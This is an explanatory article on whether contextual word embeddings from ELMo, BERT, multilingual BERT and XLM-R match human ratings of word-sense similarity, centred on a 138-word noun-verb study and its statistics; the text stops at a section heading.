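# Testing contextual word embeddings against human judgements of word-sense similarity

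## Word senses and contextual word embeddings

A word embedding is a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers, that represents a word inside a language model. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so researchers use the distance between two embeddings as a rough measure of how similar the words are in meaning. Around 2018, language models began to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word, so "bat" gets one vector in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about baseball. Linguists and computer scientists have since asked whether uses of a word that people rate as close in meaning also have vectors that are close together. The first experiments, in 2020 and 2021, tested ELMo, BERT and two multilingual models related to BERT.

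### Homonymy, polysemy and the ground between them

A word sense is one of the meanings a word can carry. In homonymy, the meanings are unrelated, as with the bat that hibernates in an attic and the bat that hits a baseball. In polysemy, they are distinct but related, as with the chicken that pecks in the yard and the chicken on the plate. One word can show both. The magazine that lies on a table and the magazine that fires its editor are related senses, while the magazine of a rifle seems unrelated to either. For this reason, *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024), a survey of work in linguistics, psychology and computing, applies the two terms to pairs of uses rather than to whole words.

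Polysemy is much more common than homonymy, though the exact difference is unknown. Trott and Bergen (2021), in their paper on *RAW-C*, a collection of sentence pairs with human ratings, cite estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonymous and as many as 84% are polysemous. Haber and Poesio cite 4% for homonymy and 40% of frequent words for polysemy, and add that some scholars think practically every content word is polysemous.

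Neither of the usual criteria for telling homonymy from polysemy works well. The first is whether two meanings share a history, but linguists have to decide how far back to look, and meanings with a common origin can become very different. For example, the printed magazine and the rifle's magazine both take their name from an older sense, a storehouse. The second is whether the meanings feel related, which depends on who is asked and in what context. Many linguists have concluded that there is no sharp boundary between homonymy and polysemy. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Word class flexibility*, a study of words that serve as both noun and verb, treat them as a continuum and do not try to draw a line.

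Human ratings support the view that similarity between word senses is a continuum. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, Haber and Poesio (2021) had people rate how similar a word's meaning was in two short sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Same-sense pairs averaged 0.89, polysemous pairs 0.73 and homonymous pairs 0.17. These averages alone would fit three separate clusters equally well, but the variation among polysemous pairs is better evidence for a continuum because it shows that some related senses are closer than others. When Haber and Poesio compared the ratings for different pairs of senses of the same word, 23% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, against 7% for same-sense pairs.

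Word senses can be distinct even if the similarity between them varies continuously. Trott and Bergen (2023) ran two behavioural experiments to compare theories of how people store word meanings, and the theory that fitted best combined distinct senses with a continuous space of meaning.

A dictionary can't supply the distances between a word's senses, for reasons the lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff explained in *I don't believe in word senses*, an essay that first appeared in 1997 (Kilgarriff, 2008). As Kilgarriff describes the job, a lexicographer finds the lines of a text collection in which a word occurs, sorts them into clusters, works out what the lines in each cluster have in common and condenses the result into a definition. Whether to lump two clusters or split them is a subjective decision, and often the opposite choice would have been just as good. A pattern of use gets its own entry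 if it is frequent enough and readers couldn't predict it from the other entries, but frequency has nothing to do with how close two senses are. Buyers also expect a numbered list, which they use to settle arguments, so the lexicographer has to write as if every word had separate, non-overlapping senses.

Linguists have devised tests for whether a word has one sense or several, and Kilgarriff discusses one of the more successful ones, using the sentence "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry." Under this test, "beans" has two senses if the sentence can't mean that Ellen bought plants and Harry bought food, and one sense if it can. The test gives sensible answers for clear cases such as "pike" (the fish and the weapon), but he found little evidence that it helps with unclear cases, where a test is needed.

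Trott and Bergen looked up their words in Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary and found that the two disagreed on whether the electric drill and the gruelling drill are senses of one word or two separate words. Neither dictionary separated "novel" as a story from "novel" as a thick object. By contrast, a lexicographer who revised the Oxford entry for "run" compiled 645 meanings. WordNet, the sense inventory that language-processing researchers use most, lists each reading as a separate sense, and its numbering doesn't show whether two senses are nearly identical or wholly unrelated.

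Erk and McCarthy (2009) noted in *Graded Word Sense Assignment* that lexical semanticists had long disputed discrete boundaries between word senses, which most computational work still assumed. In *graded sense and usage annotation*, from the same year, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord asked annotators to grade how well each WordNet sense applied instead of picking one, and in a second task to rate how similar two uses of a word were. The graded answers agreed with older annotations but weakened the case for clear-cut boundaries. Direct similarity ratings like those from the second task have become the usual standard for evaluating embeddings.

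### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Word2Vec and GloVe, the standard methods of the mid-2010s, produce static embeddings, which give each word form a single vector whatever sentence it appears in. The drawback, as researchers at Royal Holloway, University of London, explain in *Shades of meaning* (2023), is that such a vector combines all of a word's possible meanings. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ELMo, illustrates this with "play". The nearest neighbours of its GloVe vector are words like "game", "players" and "football", and none are specific to the theatre. ELMo gives "play" a contextual embedding, a vector computed for one occurrence in one sentence. When that sentence is about a baseball fielder, the nearest neighbour is another sentence about sport, and when it is about Broadway, the nearest neighbour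 is a sentence about actors.

Models of this type are built from layers. Each layer uses the vectors from the layer below to compute a new vector for every word. The models differ in how their layers use context and in the task they are trained on.

ELMo uses LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary along. One LSTM runs left to right and learns to predict the next word; another runs right to left and learns to predict the previous one. For a sentence of words $t_1, \dots, t_N$, training maximises

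$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big( \log p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k \mid t_{k+1}, \dots, t_N) \Big).$$

ELMo has two LSTM layers above an input layer that builds a vector from the word's letters, so it produces three vectors for each word. At each layer, it concatenates the left-to-right and right-to-left vectors.

Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) replaces LSTMs with a transformer, a network in which each word's new vector is a weighted mixture of information from all the words in the passage. Every layer therefore combines left and right context, whereas ELMo processes them separately and then joins the results. BERT's main training task is filling in blanks. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model has to predict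 the original tokens. A second task is to predict whether one passage follows another in the source text. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia.

Distinguishing a word's senses can require the context to its right. Haber and Poesio also tried GPT-2, a transformer that uses only the words to the left. Their test sentences all began with "The" and the target word, so GPT-2 gave each target word the same vector whatever its sense, and they had to leave the model out.

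Multilingual BERT has 12 layers, like BERT, but was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages with one shared vocabulary. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) explain in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that the model gets no marker for the input language, and that its training has no explicit mechanism to give a word and its translation similar embeddings.

Facebook AI trained XLM-R to predict masked words in more than two terabytes of monolingual web text in 100 languages. Li and colleagues describe both XLM-R and its predecessor XLM as having an extra training objective that uses parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations, but only XLM had it. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), who introduced XLM-R in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, dropped that objective because they found that longer and better-tuned training on monolingual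 text did about as well. Any likeness between, say, XLM-R's French and English vectors therefore can't come from training on translated sentence pairs. The base version, which Li and colleagues tested, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, the same as BERT-base.

BERT-base has 12 layers plus an input layer and produces 13 vectors for each token, so "the embedding of a word" is ambiguous. The input vector encodes little besides the token and its position, and context enters only from the first transformer layer upwards. Anyone who reports a similarity score has to specify the layer.

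Transformers don't always process whole words. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 subword tokens and splits any word that isn't in it, so "embeddings" becomes "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". XLM-R has 250,000 subwords to cover its 100 languages. A researcher who wants one vector for a split word must use the first piece's vector or average the vectors of all the pieces, and the choice can matter. Haber and Poesio dropped two proper nouns from their materials because averaging the pieces gave unstable similarities. ELMo avoids the problem because it builds each word's vector from its letters.

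### Measuring similarity and agreement

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. A few coordinates with extreme values, known as outlier dimensions, can dominate the sum.

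Suppose now that a researcher has a human rating $x_i$ and a cosine similarity $y_i$ for each of $n$ words. The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the points $(x_i, y_i)$ fall on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks: replace each value by its place in the order, then apply the same formula. When there are no ties it reduces to

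$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks.

Spearman's $\rho$ and Pearson's $r$ can differ, as an invented example shows. Four words have human ratings of 0, 0.4, 1.2 and 2, and a model gives them cosine similarities of 0.70, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95. The model has swapped the bottom two words, so two of the rank differences are 1 and the others 0, and $\rho$ is 0.8. Pearson's $r$ is 0.94, because the swapped words have nearly the same cosine and the swap has little effect on the linear fit. Spearman suits a comparison with human ratings because a step on a rating scale need not equal any fixed step in cosine. Li and colleagues use Spearman, while Haber and Poesio report Pearson, so their figures are not directly comparable. A study that correlates cosine *distance* with rated similarity will get a negative number when the model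 does well, unless it flips the sign.

### Probing without a classifier

Probing tests what information a model's internal vectors hold, often by training a small classifier on them. Peters and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict parts of speech from ELMo's vectors, and it scored 97.3% on the first LSTM layer and 96.8% on the second. For word senses they used a simpler method, averaging the vectors of each sense in a hand-labelled text collection and assigning every new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. The second layer did better on this task, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 69.0 against 67.4 for the first.

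Comparisons with human similarity ratings usually involve no additional training. The researcher computes the cosine between the unmodified vectors and correlates it with the ratings. Because there is no classifier, the result can't be due to one learning the distinction from its training labels. However, a low correlation is hard to interpret, since the vectors may contain the information in a form that cosine doesn't capture.

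Whether embedding distances match human judgements matters for interpretability, the effort to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. An embedding reflects a word's spelling and its place in the sentence as well as its meaning, so a small distance does not necessarily mean a similar sense. Li and colleagues wanted to measure how far meaning shifts between noun and verb uses in dozens of languages without relying on dictionaries, and first checked their method against human ratings of 138 English words. A good match would justify reading distances as differences in meaning, at least for words like those rated, but would not show that the model uses those distances to predict text.

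Trott and Bergen separate two abilities that a model of word meaning needs: telling distinct senses apart, and adjusting a single sense to its context in the graded way that people do. People may well find a cheetah's running more similar to a jaguar's than to a toddler's, though a dictionary would list all three under one sense. A model could sort every labelled sense correctly and still get these similarities wrong, and a test that scores only the labels would not detect the error.

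## The test of ELMo, BERT, multilingual BERT and XLM-R on 138 noun-verb words

Li and colleagues used embeddings to try to settle a dispute in linguistics about words that serve as both noun and verb. Many languages have such words. English has "dance" and "work", and Mundari, a language of eastern India, has "buru", which means "mountain" as a noun and "to heap up" as a verb. Some linguists think such a word starts out in one class and speakers then convert it to the other. Others think it has no fixed class. If the conversion view is right, the converted use should resemble other derived words, which tend to be rarer and narrower in meaning than the words they come from. A word that people use mostly as a noun should then have more varied meanings as a noun than as a verb.

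Li and colleagues first checked distances between contextual embeddings against the English ratings, then used the distances to test this prediction in many languages.

### Five ratings per word

The list consists of the 138 most frequent noun-verb words in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of written and spoken English. It includes homonyms such as "bear".

The raters were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. For each word, five workers wrote one sentence with the word as a noun and one with it as a verb, then rated how similar the two senses were on a scale from 0 to 2. The sentences served as a quality check, and Li and colleagues discarded a rating if its sentences made no sense. The average of a word's ratings is its human score. The published scores are spread as follows:

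| Human score | Number of words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 40 | aim, dance, help, love |
| 1.8 | 5 | dream, record |
| 1.6 | 22 | call, cut, smoke, work |
| 1.4 | 5 | plant, run |
| 1.2 | 8 | match, show |
| 1.0 | 8 | dress, light |
| 0.8 | 9 | drive, force |
| 0.6 | 13 | back, hold, sort |
| 0.4 | 6 | fire, play |
| 0.2 | 9 | cross, hand, set |
| 0.0 | 13 | bear, head, ring, store |

All the scores are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five ratings of 0, 1 or 2 must be. Averages of four ratings would sometimes be 0.5 or 1.5, so Li and colleagues probably replaced the ratings they discarded. All five raters agreed in 53 cases, 40 times on a 2 and 13 times on a 0.

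The lowest-scoring words include some with related senses and some with unrelated ones. "Bear" scored 0, as expected, because the animal and the act of carrying are unrelated. "Store" and "hand" scored 0.0 and 0.2, but a linguist would call them polysemous, because a store is a place that stores things and people hand things over with their hands. The scale apparently measured whether the two senses felt alike, which is a stricter condition than being related.

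Because the raters wrote their own sentences, they may also have rated different pairs of senses. For the noun "match", one person may write about football and another about lighting a candle. The score of 1.2 for "match" could mean that all five raters saw a moderate similarity, or that they rated different senses. Other studies avoid this by showing every rater the same sentences.

With so few raters, a single answer can move a word a long way in the ranking. The 40 words at 2.0 share rank 20.5, the average of ranks 1 to 40. If one rater had given "aim" a 1 instead of a 2, its score would have been 1.8 and its rank 42.5. Li and colleagues don't report how well the raters agreed with one another, so we can't compare the models with human agreement.

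### From vectors to a correlation

To get the models' scores, Li and colleagues used BNCbaby, a four-million-word subset of the corpus in which software has tagged each word's part of speech. For a given word and a given layer, let $E_n$ be the set of contextual embeddings of its noun uses and $E_v$ the set for its verb uses. The mean vectors are

$$p_n = \frac{1}{|E_n|}\sum_{x \in E_n} x, \qquad p_v = \frac{1}{|E_v|}\sum_{x \in E_v} x$$

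and the model's score for the word is the cosine of the angle between $p_n$ and $p_v$. Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual sentences. Every one of the 138 words has at least 80 uses in each class, though the numbers can be very uneven: "head" occurs 1,355 times as a noun and 96 times as a verb.

Suppose, to take an invented case with two numbers per vector, that "force" has two noun uses with the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1) and two verb uses with the vectors (0, 2) and (2, 2). The mean vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine is

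$$\frac{2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = 0.80.$$

Now add two more words with invented cosines, and compare them with the real human scores:

| Word | Human score | Human rank | Cosine (invented) | Model rank | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aim | 2.0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| force | 0.8 | 2 | 0.80 | 3 | −1 |
| cross | 0.2 | 3 | 0.85 | 2 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the Spearman correlation is

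$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{3\,(3^2 - 1)} = 0.5.$$

This hypothetical model ranks "aim" highest, as people do, but swaps the other two words. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with all 138 words for every layer of every model. They call the model's score a cosine distance, but the correlations they plot are positive, so they must have used cosine similarity or flipped the sign.

The real data have ties, which the short formula can't handle. The usual remedy is to give tied words the average of their ranks and compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Some researchers think that too many ties make Spearman unsuitable. *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) used Pearson instead because the averaged ratings of its 1,225 document pairs had only 67 distinct values. The 138 words have 11 distinct scores.

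It is possible to work out how much the ties cost. A model's cosines will practically never tie, so no model can match the human ranking perfectly. If $t_j$ is the number of words that share the $j$-th score, the highest correlation a model without ties can reach is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_j (t_j^3 - t_j)}{n^3 - n}}$$

which comes to 0.98 for the published scores. The ties therefore hardly lower the ceiling. They do mean that the test contains no information about the order of the 40 words at the top.

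The more serious consequence of this distribution is that a model can score highly by distinguishing only "same meaning" from "not quite the same meaning". A model that separated the 67 words with scores of 1.6 or more from the other 71, and treated all the words within each group alike, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Showing that a model follows the finer gradations would take a test with more words in the middle of the scale, or a separate analysis of those words.

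### Why the GloVe baseline is not trivial

Li and colleagues ran the same procedure on GloVe's static embeddings. The comparison depends on words appearing in different forms, because GloVe gives "work" the same vector as a noun and as a verb. If every use of a word had the same form, its two mean vectors would be identical, all 138 cosines would equal 1, and the words could not be ranked.

The baseline works because the corpus groups inflected forms under one lemma. The noun uses of "work" include "work" and "works", while the verb uses also include "worked" and "working". GloVe has a separate vector for each form, so the cosine between the mean noun and verb vectors depends on how far apart the forms' vectors are and how often each form occurs in each class.

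Some of that variation reflects meaning, but some doesn't. "Rang" occurs only as a verb, and GloVe learns its vector from text about bells and telephones, so that vector pulls the verb mean of "ring" away from jewellery. "Cut" and "set" inflect in the same way. Neither changes in the past tense, and the "-ing" form is the only one specific to the verb. Yet the raters gave "cut" a 1.6 and "set" a 0.2, a difference we can't infer from how the words inflect.

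A contextual model's correlation is therefore evidence that context helps only if it is higher than GloVe's, not just above zero. BERT's was higher, but inflected forms also affect contextual embeddings, so part of a contextual model's score could come from the same cues available to GloVe.

### Results by model and layer

BERT and multilingual BERT matched the human scores better than ELMo and XLM-R did. In all three transformers, the correlation rose until about layer 4 and then stayed roughly level up to layer 12.

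Li and colleagues show the correlations only on a plot whose scale is marked from 0 to 0.6, so even the best layers are well short of a perfect match. The exact values don't seem to be in print anywhere. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022), a doctoral thesis, reprints the plot and the ratings but doesn't give the correlation values. The instructions published with Li and colleagues' code explain how to reproduce the English part of their later cross-language analysis, but not the layer curves.

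BERT's curve is flat from layer 4 onwards, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion, repeated in the thesis, that BERT's upper layers best reflect human judgement. The plot suggests that the lowest layers are worse than the rest, and that the choice among the others makes little difference. Li and colleagues used the final layer in the rest of their work, which on this evidence was harmless but no better than using layer 5.

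A smaller inconsistency involves two plots that show BERT's vectors for every use of "work" and "ring", reduced to two dimensions. The noun and verb uses of "work" overlap heavily, and those of "ring" hardly at all. Li and colleagues present the words as opposite ends of the scale, with human scores of 2 and 0. However, the table of ratings gives "work" a score of 1.6, behind 45 other words. This doesn't affect the correlations if they were computed from the table, but "love" or "help" would have been a better example.

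The comparison between models isn't tightly controlled either. Li and colleagues used a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, while their multilingual BERT keeps capitals. The two models also differ in training text, vocabulary and number of languages, so we can't tell from the results which of these differences matters.

XLM-R also stands out in the table below, which gives the average cosine distance between a word's noun and verb mean vectors in the British National Corpus, separately for words used mostly as nouns and words used mostly as verbs.

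| Model | Mostly nouns | Mostly verbs |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.389 | 0.357 |
| BERT | 0.122 | 0.112 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.189 | 0.169 |
| XLM-R | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A distance of 0.004 means a cosine of 0.996 between the two mean vectors. In XLM-R's final layer, nearly every word seems to mean the same as a noun and as a verb, possibly because of a few outlier dimensions. But small distances don't by themselves explain a low Spearman correlation, which depends only on order. If XLM-R gave "aim", "force" and "cross" cosines of 0.998, 0.996 and 0.993, its correlation with the human scores for those words would be 1. XLM-R did badly because it put the words in the wrong order, and the small distances are at most a symptom of whatever caused that.

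The table also shows why raw distances should not be compared between models. ELMo's distances are about three times as large as BERT's, but the difference in meaning between English nouns and verbs does not depend on the model.

### How well 138 words can separate the models

Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the correlations and no test of whether one model is significantly better than another. This was normal practice. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues had complained four years earlier, in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), that researchers consistently left out significance tests when comparing word vectors with human ratings.

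To see how much uncertainty there is, suppose that a layer has a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores. The standard way to get an interval is the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation $r$ into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.5$, $z$ is 0.549, and with 138 words the standard error is 0.086. The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.381 to 0.718, which corresponds to correlations from 0.36 to 0.62. The interval for a Spearman correlation is slightly wider. The intervals for a layer at 0.45 and a layer at 0.55 would therefore mostly overlap.

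The two layers may still be distinguishable. The interval describes how much a correlation would change with a different set of words, but both layers were tested on the same words and the same raters' scores, so an odd score for "store" would hurt both. The comparison should therefore test whether the difference between the two correlations is larger than chance would produce. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, a statistical comparison of methods for this problem, calls it malpractice to test each correlation on its own and then compare the outcomes.

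One suitable method is Steiger's test, which dates from 1980. With $z_A$ and $z_B$ for the transformed correlations of models A and B with the human scores, it computes

$$Z = (z_A - z_B)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2-2s}}$$

Here $s$ estimates how strongly the two correlations vary together, and it increases as the two models rank the words more similarly. A $Z$ above 1.96 or below $-1.96$ is significant at the 5% level.

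If two models have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 on the 138 words, whether the difference is significant depends on how strongly their rankings correlate with each other. If that correlation is 0.9, $Z$ is 3.15 and the p-value is about 0.002. If it is 0.5, $Z$ drops to 1.48 and the p-value is 0.14, which is not significant. To judge the gaps in the plot, a reader would need to know how similar BERT's ranking is to ELMo's, which Li and colleagues don't report.

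Pushpendre Rastogi's thesis, *Representation Learning for Words and Entities* (2019), gives approximate thresholds for a significant difference between two models, which can be used without the models' full rankings. With 203 word pairs, a difference smaller than 0.051 can't be significant if the models' rankings correlate below 0.9, nor can one smaller than 0.115 if they correlate below 0.5. With 65 pairs, the thresholds are 0.092 and 0.206. They are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for 138 words they are about 0.06 and 0.14. A difference above the threshold can still be non-significant.

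So a difference of 0.03 between BERT and multilingual BERT would not be evidence that either is better, while a lead of 0.2 over ELMo would probably be real. Using a statistical test matters more than which one is chosen. The paper on *cocor*, a software package by Diedenhofen and Musch that runs many such tests, cites a comparison that found none of them best in all circumstances.

The rise over the first four layers is better supported than the ranking of the models. Neighbouring layers of one model probably order the words in much the same way, which makes small differences between them easier to detect. The rise also appears in three separately trained transformers, though these results are not independent because they come from the same words and ratings.

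The highest correlation in the plot is also probably too high, because it is the largest of about 40 noisy correlations, one for each layer of each model. Faruqui and colleagues make a related point about word-similarity datasets. Researchers don't split them into tuning and test sets, so anyone who chooses settings by their score on such a dataset is in effect tuning on the test set. Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using the final layer of every model instead of each model's best layer.

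Noise in the ratings makes all of these comparisons harder. If the averages of five ratings have a reliability of 0.8, for example, 20% of their variance is noise, and even a model that captured the real differences perfectly would have an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89. A model with a true correlation of 0.6 would score about 0.54. Noise lowers all the models' scores in the same proportion, so it doesn't favour any of them, but it shrinks the gaps between them. More raters would reduce this effect, and more words would narrow the intervals. Similarly, *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?* (2020) found almost no significant differences between ways of measuring the similarity of medical terms on two small existing datasets, and concluded that the datasets were too small to show which was better.

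### Nouns and verbs differ in more than meaning

Each of the 138 comparisons is between a noun and a verb. Embeddings contain a lot of information about part of speech, as Peters and colleagues showed for ELMo with a classifier. The distance between a word's mean noun embedding and its mean verb embedding therefore reflects grammar as well as meaning, and the test can't separate the two.

How much this matters depends on whether the grammatical component varies from word to word. If being a verb instead of a noun moved every word's mean vector by the same amount, all the distances would grow but their order might well stay the same, in which case the Spearman correlation would not change. But the amount surely varies. "Sort" occurs 1,613 times as a noun in BNCbaby, presumably often in the phrase "sort of", which speakers use much like an adverb. The noun's mean vector will reflect that phrase,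 whereas a rater asked to write a sentence with the noun "sort" may have thought of a kind of bread. The same holds for "place" in "take place" and "order" in "in order to". These differences could make a model's ranking differ from the human one even if its vectors for individual uses were excellent.

Averaging is a second source of the mismatch. The raters judged one noun sense and one verb sense, while the mean vector blends all the senses that occur in the corpus. For "plant", the noun mean combines greenery with factories. A low correlation may therefore arise because the corpus and the raters' judgements cover different senses, rather than because of a fault in the model.

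The two-dimensional plots of "work" and "ring" are some evidence that part of speech doesn't outweigh meaning, at least in BERT. The plots show the two directions in which the vectors vary most. If part of speech dominated, the noun and verb uses of "work" would form separate clusters there, but they overlap. However, Li and colleagues show only two words, and the noun and verb uses could still differ in the other dimensions, which also affect the cosine. Trott and Bergen avoided this problem in RAW-C by comparing nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs.

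Li and colleagues had good reason to test noun-verb pairs, since they wanted to measure how meaning shifts between noun and verb. But a model's correlation with ratings of those pairs is weak evidence that it would do well on the two noun senses of "chicken".

### The same measure in 25 languages

Li and colleagues then applied the distances to languages without ratings. They started from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated texts, and kept the 37 languages with at least 100,000 tokens. They counted a lemma as flexible if it occurred at least 10 times and its rarer class made up at least 5% of its uses.

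Dictionary conventions can hide words that serve as both noun and verb. In French, "voyage" means both "a trip" and "he travels", but the annotation lists the noun under "voyage" and the verb under "voyager". Li and colleagues therefore merged any two lemmas that share an inflected form. This caused some mistakes, such as merging the French words for "aeroplane" and "to have" because "avions" means both "aeroplanes" and "we had". Without merging, only 6 of the 37 languages would have passed their threshold, which required at least 2.5% of noun lemmas and 2.5% of verb lemmas to be flexible. With merging, 27 passed. They then dropped Old Russian, which multilingual BERT doesn't cover, and Korean, whose annotation departs from the standard format. For each of the remaining 25 languages, they ran 10 million tokens of Wikipedia through multilingual BERT.

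They computed two kinds of quantity. The semantic shift of a lemma is the cosine distance between its noun and verb mean vectors, as in the test on English. Its semantic variation measures how widely the uses within one class are spread around their mean:

$$V_n = \frac{1}{|E_n|}\sum_{x \in E_n} \lVert x - p_n \rVert$$

where the double bars stand for the ordinary straight-line distance, and $V_v$ is the corresponding quantity for verbs. Each lemma needed at least 30 uses in each class. Li and colleagues also cut the more frequent class down at random to the size of the other, so that frequency alone would not inflate its spread.

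The results for semantic shift were mostly negative. Some linguists had suggested that English words change more in meaning when a noun becomes a verb than when a verb becomes a noun. Li and colleagues found this in English, with average shifts of 0.175 and 0.160 respectively. But only three of the 25 languages had a significant difference, and in Croatian and Latin it went the other way. Since 25 tests at the 5% level produce one or two false positives on average, three significant results are weak evidence. The English result has some additional support, because ELMo and BERT showed a difference in the same direction as multilingual BERT, on both Wikipedia and the British National Corpus.

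The results for variation were much more consistent. In 20 languages there was a significant difference between a lemma's more frequent class and its rarer one, and in all 20 the more frequent class varied more, as the conversion view predicts. Chance can't plausibly explain 20 results in the same direction. Nor can the fact that flexible lemmas are more often nouns than verbs, because verbs varied more than nouns in 14 of the 17 languages with a significant difference. Li and colleagues note that 18 of the 25 languages are Indo-European and that the result may not hold beyond that family.

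The ratings of the 138 words validate the method only for English, so their support for these findings is partly indirect. It is an assumption that multilingual BERT's distances follow meaning equally well in Finnish or Hebrew. German has the largest shifts of all 25 languages, 0.382 from noun to verb and 0.355 from verb to noun, while Indonesian has 0.034 and 0.048. But part of the German distance probably comes from spelling, because German capitalizes its nouns and the version of multilingual BERT that Li and colleagues used keeps capitals. This is less of a problem for comparisons within one language, which Li and colleagues rely on.

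The other gap is that the variation measure, on which the main conclusion rests, has no direct check against human judgement. People rated how similar a word's noun and verb senses are, and the test compared those ratings with the cosine between two mean vectors, which is the shift measure. Nobody rated how varied a word's noun uses are among themselves. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the variation measure as validated on human ratings of similarity. I would expect a model good at one measure to be good at the other, but the spread of the vectors around their mean also depends on how varied the surrounding sentences are, and a frequent class may appear in more kinds of sentence without having more meanings.

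The English figures also depend on the model. With BERT and multilingual BERT, the more frequent class varies more, by one or two per cent, and this is significant in both corpora. XLM-R shows no significant difference in either. ELMo shows none in the British National Corpus and a significant difference in the opposite direction on Wikipedia. Li and colleagues write that the models agree in almost every significant case, and they mention a different exception, nouns on Wikipedia, where words like "ring" have technical senses.

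Later work has cited the finding without these details. *Noun2Verb* (2022), a study of how people turn nouns into new verbs, summarises Li and colleagues' work as an investigation of 37 languages that supports the directional view. Li and colleagues give the same number in their abstract, but they counted flexible words in 37 languages and applied the embedding measures to 25.

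## How people's ratings of sense similarity are collected

Most researchers who collect ratings of sense similarity, unlike Li and colleagues, choose the sentences or senses beforehand and show the same ones to several people. They differ in where they get the sentences, what they ask raters to do with them and which answers they discard, and these choices affect the scores models later get.

### Rating pairs of sentences from real text

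In *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2009) showed raters two sentences with the same word in bold and asked how similar in meaning the word's two uses were. Raters answered on a scale of 1 (completely different), 2 (mostly different), 3 (similar), 4 (very similar) and 5 (identical). They could also say that they couldn't compare the two uses, for instance because one sentence was unclear.

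The sentences came from a collection of English web text. For each of 34 words, three raters judged all 45 pairings of 10 sentences, except that "bar" had only nine usable sentences, so each person rated 1,521 pairs. The researchers dropped nine pairs that at least one rater couldn't decide on. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord (2013) added a second round with eight raters, 26 words and 1,170 pairs, of which they dropped 28. The second group also saw an extra sentence of context on either side.

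Erk and colleagues deliberately used untrained raters. They wanted to know how ordinary speakers perceive meaning, and they suspected that teaching people a set of ready-made senses would push them towards all-or-nothing answers. They also left disagreements unresolved and, in the 2013 paper, averaged all the answers. In one pair of sentences for "dismiss", one is about dismissing our actions as irrelevant and the other is about thanking your inner gremlin for its opinion and then dismissing it. The eight raters gave this pair 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, an average of 3.125. Most of them saw a partial similarity, but an even split between 1s and 5s would have produced nearly the same average.

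Raters used the middle of the scale, with answers of 2, 3 or 4 making up 52% of the total in the first round and 39% in the second.

Erk and colleagues also tested whether the ratings behave like distances. In ordinary space, one side of a triangle can't be longer than the other two together. The psychologist Amos Tversky had argued that similarity judgements break this rule. For example, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If uses of a word behaved like this, no arrangement of points in space could match people's judgements exactly. Erk and colleagues converted each average similarity $s$ into a distance of $6 - s$ and checked every set of three sentences for the same word. The rule held for 99.2% of the sets in the first round and all the sets in the second.

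The test is easier to pass than it appears from these figures, because the conversion puts two identical uses at a distance of 1 instead of 0. A rater answering at random would satisfy the rule in 76% of cases, but every individual rater satisfied it in at least 93%.

### A slider and short invented sentences

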